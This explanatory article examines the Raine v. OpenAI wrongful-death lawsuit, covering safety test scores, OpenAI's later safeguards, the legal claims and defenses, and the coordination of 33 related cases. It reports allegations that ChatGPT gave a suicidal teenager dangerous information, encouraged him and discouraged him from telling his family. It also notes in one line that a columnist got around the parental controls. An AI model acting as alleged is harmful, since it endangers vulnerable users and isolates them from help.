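Later tests gave mixed results. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, and that it remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and other dangers to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had used the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections. In November, Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry lab found that leading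 chatbots, including ChatGPT, handled explicit messages about suicide fairly well in short exchanges but did much worse in long, realistic ones. As of December 2026, ChatGPT runs on newer models, so none of these scores describes the current app.

### Where the 1,500 came from

Raine took Altman's estimate of 1,500 deaths a week as proof that Altman knew "exactly what the stakes are."

In the Carlson interview, Altman said that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week worldwide and that about 10% of the world's population talks to ChatGPT. He combined the two figures to get 1,500 a week. The 15,000 figure is about right, since the World Health Organization estimates more than 720,000 suicides a year, or roughly 14,000 a week.

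The estimate is based on population suicide rates, not chat logs. It assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, although they differ in age, income and country. The result is a rough count of users who die by suicide, whether or not they discussed it with ChatGPT. Altman then guessed that they had "probably" talked to it about suicide, but the phrase "talking explicitly about suicide" was Raine's.

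In October 2025, six weeks after the hearing, OpenAI published a better figure, based on an analysis of chats. It estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. The people counted are in distress, but most will not die by suicide, and the same person may be counted in many weeks. Dividing 1,500 by 1.2 million would not give a death rate, because the two numbers describe different groups.

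The later figure supports Raine's case better than the one he used because it shows that OpenAI can look for these conversations across its whole service. That makes it harder to argue that nobody could have noticed Adam's conversations.

### What OpenAI changed

In his essay on the morning of the hearing, Altman promised that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages and treat anyone it was unsure about as a minor. It would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even when the request seemed harmless. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and the danger was imminent. The promise not to discuss suicide with teenagers matched what Raine told Klobuchar that afternoon, but his main request, that OpenAI guarantee safety or withdraw GPT-4o, went further.

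OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. OpenAI also said that trained staff would review signs of acute distress and alert parents. Edelson PC wrote in October that the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide, which seems to contradict that announcement. The firm also objected that the controls are optional and that parents have to know they need them. This objection is stronger, since Adam's parents thought he was using a homework helper.

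Within days, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around the controls in minutes, as Raine told Booker. On 14 October, Altman announced that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks enough to relax its restrictions for most users, and that a new version would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. The parents' lawyers called this a victory lap and complained that OpenAI's new eight-member advisory council on well-being included no expert in suicide prevention.

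OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. The system estimates age from signals such as the hours when someone uses the account, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can verify their age. It could help identify teenagers who lie about their age or never mention it. If ChatGPT had already recorded that Adam was 16, though, the system might have added little in his case, because the missing safeguard was a rule for acting on his age.

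OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o in February 2026 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did not say that the model was unsafe.

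## What does Raine v. OpenAI claim, and where does it stand?

Adam's parents want a San Francisco jury to find that GPT-4o was unsafe and helped cause his death. As of early December 2026, the case has not gone to trial. It is now one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI before the same judge.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is case CGC-25-628528 in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew and Maria Raine are suing for their own loss and as Adam's legal successors, which lets them bring claims he could have brought himself. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors whose names the family does not yet know. The family's law firm, Edelson PC, accuses the investors of pressing OpenAI to release GPT-4o early.

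### The seven claims

Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025) and the amended version that replaced it two months later list the same seven claims. The first two are for strict product liability, which would not require the family to prove that OpenAI was careless.

The first claim is that GPT-4o had a defective design. Under California law, a design is defective if either the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or the dangers of the design outweighed its benefits. The second test helps plaintiffs by shifting the burden of proof. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits were greater.

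Edelson PC proposes a safer design in which the chatbot automatically ends conversations about self-harm, much as ChatGPT already refused some requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI can reply that cutting off a suicidal teenager is dangerous too. The lawyers also cite a more convincing alternative from an open letter that a group of clinicians published the day after Raine testified. The clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, then direct the user to someone they trust or to 988.

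The second claim is that OpenAI failed to warn people about dangers it knew of, or could have known of from the science of the time. The family must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Edelson PC argues that a warning would have let Adam's parents monitor or prevent his use of ChatGPT. This is plausible only if they would have seen the warning.

The third and fourth claims treat the same two failings as negligence. The family must prove that OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care and did less than a reasonable company would have done. For all four claims, they must also show that the failing was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In California, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause.

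The fifth claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law lets people sue over violations of other laws that they could not otherwise enforce themselves. Edelson PC cites the criminal law against deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide, and the law requiring psychotherapists to have a license. The criminal law will be hard to apply to OpenAI, because the family would have to show that the company deliberately encouraged a suicide even though its software wrote the messages.

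This law does not provide damages, but the family can recover what Adam paid for his subscription and ask for a court order. The subscription fee matters because a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue under this law.

The court order the Raines want would go well beyond what Matthew Raine asked of OpenAI in the Senate. It would require age verification, parental consent for minors, refusals that users cannot get around, quarterly audits by an independent monitor, and reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. In the body of the complaint, though not in the final list of requests, the lawyers also ask OpenAI to delete models and training data built without proper safeguards from the conversations of Adam and other minors.

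The sixth claim, for wrongful death, covers what Matthew and Maria lost, including Adam's love and companionship, the financial support he might have given them, and the cost of his funeral. They must prove that OpenAI's wrongful conduct caused his death.

The seventh is a survival action, which carries on the claims Adam would have had if he had lived. It covers his suffering and financial losses before he died. If a jury decided that ChatGPT made his last months worse but did not cause his death, this claim could in principle succeed even if the wrongful death claim failed. The complaint does not state an amount for any of the damages.

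### Why the October 2025 amendment matters

Edelson PC filed the amended complaint on 22 October 2025. It mainly added the argument that OpenAI deliberately removed its protections against self-harm when it changed the Model Spec. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the Financial Times that this made it a fundamentally different case, about deliberate conduct.

The change matters most for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a family. The Raines seek them through the product, negligence and survival claims, but not the wrongful death claim. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, they need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than the rest of the case requires. To win punitive damages from a company, they must also show that a senior person there committed, authorized or approved that conduct.

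Malice can mean either wanting to hurt Adam or despicable conduct by someone who knowingly disregards other people's safety. Edelson PC alleges the second kind. A company might fit that description if it removed a protection it knew was saving lives in order to keep people chatting, but probably not if it wrote confusing instructions.

That makes the Model Spec argument risky for the family. The published text kept its ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, and OpenAI's lawyers will surely show it to the jury. Edelson PC also alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team's objections. But according to Fortune, Mira Murati was the one who told safety staff that the launch date could not move. The family will need internal documents or witnesses to prove the allegation about Altman.

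### What OpenAI says in its defense

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

His parents also acknowledge this history in their complaint. They argue that OpenAI should have expected vulnerable teenagers to turn to ChatGPT in a crisis. California law partly supports them, since a defendant can be liable for harming someone who was already unusually vulnerable. But OpenAI can still use the history to argue that Adam might have died even without ChatGPT.

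Press reports say OpenAI also wrote that Adam had looked for information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service. If he did, that would weaken the claim that he needed ChatGPT for information, but it would not account for the messages that discouraged him from letting his family know. Edelson PC argues that ChatGPT's specific replies, up to his last night, contributed directly to his death.

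In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI said Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted, with "cries for help, which he said were ignored," according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Edelson responded that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else," PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports.

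OpenAI describes what Adam told ChatGPT, not what other people saw or did, so this is weak evidence that he was ignored. His parents say ChatGPT was encouraging him to believe that his family did not really see him. If he had come to believe that, the conversations could have partly shaped his account of being ignored, though the account could also be true. Testimony from the people he mentioned would be much better evidence than the chats alone.

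OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of an NBC News report. In its terms, the company required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. It also banned asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*.

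Edelson called this argument amazing and said Adam had used ChatGPT as it was designed to work. It looks like the weakest of OpenAI's defenses. Misuse is generally a defense only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and OpenAI had published an example of how its model should answer a suicidal user two months before Adam died. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, and lets their heirs do so if the minor dies. The warning about facts is irrelevant because the family's complaint is not that ChatGPT gave false information.

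Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* also lists comparative fault among the defenses. That defense would let a jury divide responsibility between OpenAI and others, which could reduce what the company pays if it loses.

OpenAI has complained that the parents quoted the chats selectively. In a December 2025 update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company wrote that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts under seal, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The family's willingness to release more is some evidence that they are not hiding context, though that depends on which parts they want to keep private.

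### The request for the memorial list

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the family for a full list of people who attended Adam's memorial, as well as videos, photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request intentional harassment. In its December update, OpenAI said its principles included "only seeking information that's relevant to the case."

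OpenAI's request for the names of people who attended the memorial was arguably relevant. California lets each side ask for material that could lead to usable evidence, and some of the mourners may have known how Adam was feeling and whether he had asked anyone for help. But attending a memorial is weak evidence that someone knew him well. OpenAI could instead have asked his parents to name his close friends, relatives and teachers, without leaving every mourner to wonder whether a lawyer would call.

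There is no public report on whether the family handed over the list. In February 2026, the court temporarily barred both sides from filing discovery motions but ordered them to keep negotiating over incomplete responses.

### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

OpenAI argues in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Strict product liability applies only to products, so if OpenAI is right, the family's first two claims fail. The negligence claims could continue, but the family would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

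Product liability law has traditionally covered physical objects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product, even though two readers who relied on it became seriously ill. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's replies are like the text of that book. The Raines can answer that they are suing over the software's design, including its memory, its conversational manner and its failure to end the conversations.

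Two rulings in late 2023 differed on whether product liability claims against social media companies could proceed. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected those claims but allowed a negligence claim. A month later, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, considered each platform feature separately instead of classifying whole platforms as products or services. She let product liability claims proceed over some features, including inadequate parental controls and age checks.

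The closest ruling on a chatbot came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida treated the app as a product, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) reports. She limited this to claims about the app's design, not the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review her decision.

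The Tech Justice Law Project also stressed that Conway kept Character.AI's founders in the case. Her ruling is of limited help to the Raines' claims against Altman, because she was deciding whether a Florida court had power over the founders. Altman lives in California, and the question in the case there is what he personally did.

None of these rulings binds the San Francisco court. In a lawsuit against Uber, McLaughlin (2023, *Tentative Ruling*) noted that a California trial court's written rulings set no precedent. McLaughlin also concluded that alleging that an app is a product is enough to get a strict liability claim past an early challenge. If the judge in the ChatGPT cases agrees, the main dispute will come later, over the evidence.

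Gonzalez Rogers's approach seems the most sensible, because a chatbot has features of both. A missing parental alert is clearly a matter of design. The message asking Adam not to leave evidence of his plans is harder to classify because it consists of words. But those words came from a model OpenAI had trained, not from a human author, so it is hard to separate what ChatGPT wrote from how OpenAI built it.

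### When is someone else responsible for a suicide?

Even if ChatGPT is a defectively designed product, the family must show that the defect caused Adam's death. California courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which can keep others from being held liable.

The leading case is *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 appeals court decision that treats careless and intentional wrongs differently. A careless defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person could still understand and control the decision to die, but may be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, it is enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

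This could be a serious obstacle for the Raines. OpenAI can argue that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that nothing the chatbot did took away his control. The amended complaint doesn't clearly bring the case under the broader rule either. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI deliberately changed its safeguards and consciously ignored the danger, but not that anyone there meant to cause Adam distress.

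The family has a good counterargument, which is that courts often hold a defendant responsible for a later act that the defendant should have guarded against. OpenAI had safeguards against suicide because it knew that some users would be suicidal. It would be odd if the suicide of one of those users automatically excused a failure of the safeguards. It is also unclear how strictly a modern court would apply *Tate* to a claim about a defective product.

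OpenAI may also rely on *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a case about a young man who died by suicide after pastors had counseled him. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not professional therapists have no general duty to prevent a suicide. OpenAI could argue by the same reasoning that a chatbot company has no such duty either.

The Raines claim that ChatGPT not only failed to help Adam but put him at greater risk by giving him dangerous information, encouraging him and keeping him from people who might have stepped in. The difference between failing to help and adding to the risk will probably matter more than whether ChatGPT resembled a therapist. The jury would also need the full transcripts to weigh those replies against the ones that urged him to get help.

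### Section 230 and free speech

OpenAI has invoked Section 230, according to Particle.news. This 1996 federal law generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content that someone else provides, so a person usually cannot sue a social media company over another user's post.

The defense fits ChatGPT badly because OpenAI's model wrote the replies that the family is suing over. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said they do not think it covers AI chatbots. OpenAI could argue that its model only reworks other people's text, but that is hard to believe of a message about Adam's relationship with his brother.

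It is less clear whether OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment, which Particle.news does not list among the company's defenses. In the Garcia case, Conway's early ruling treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product, not speech, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

If OpenAI invokes the First Amendment, a likely precedent is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988). A California appeals court threw out a lawsuit by parents whose son had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, finding that the songs were protected speech and that the death was not foreseeable. The comparison is limited because Osbourne recorded the same songs for everyone and knew nothing about the listener, while ChatGPT was answering one boy who had told it he was suicidal.

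### From one lawsuit to 33

On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more lawsuits in California, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). They then asked for a coordinated proceeding that would put those cases and the Raines' before one judge. The Tech Justice Law Project had helped bring the original Raine complaint, but only Edelson PC appears on the amended one.

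Matthew Raine opposed the request and OpenAI supported it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The order does not include Raine's reasons. But his case was the oldest, and OpenAI had already answered his complaint, so he had the most to lose from waiting for the others. OpenAI also had a separate request pending to pause proceedings.

Judge Stephen Murphy heard arguments on 30 January 2026 and agreed to coordinate the cases, which became *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. He paused them all until a new judge took over. Under coordination, one judge manages the shared evidence and legal questions, but each family keeps its own claims, so the lawsuits do not become a class action.

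Press reports gave different totals for the number of cases:

- Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 after the hearing.
- Murphy's written order of 3 February lists 12, as does MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In a footnote, Murphy declined to include another case, *Knowlton*, because he had not received proof of proper notice. That probably accounts for the thirteenth.
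- Mealey's (2026), in *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT*, reported in March that the state's Judicial Council had agreed to coordinate an "initial batch" of ten. Why it was ten is unclear.

In July 2026, the families' lawyers told the new judge, Ethan Schulman, that about two dozen cases could soon become 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Microsoft is a defendant in some of the cases, though the Raines did not name it in their complaint. In August, Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. He warned that he would restructure the team if its members did not work together (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

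By 1 December the San Francisco Focal counted 33 cases. One of the newest comes from Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026. The family's allegations center on chats in March and April, after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so the litigation now extends beyond the model Adam used. That may help the Raines argue that the problem lay in OpenAI's choices rather than in one unlucky release, but it also gives Schulman more to work through before any case goes to trial.

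Other courts could rule on similar questions first. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate wrongful death case against OpenAI while the California cases went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that the risk of a user harming others may differ from the risk of self-harm. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

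As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Schulman has ruled on any challenge to the complaints, set a trial date or chosen which cases to try first. There is also no report that the Raines have settled.
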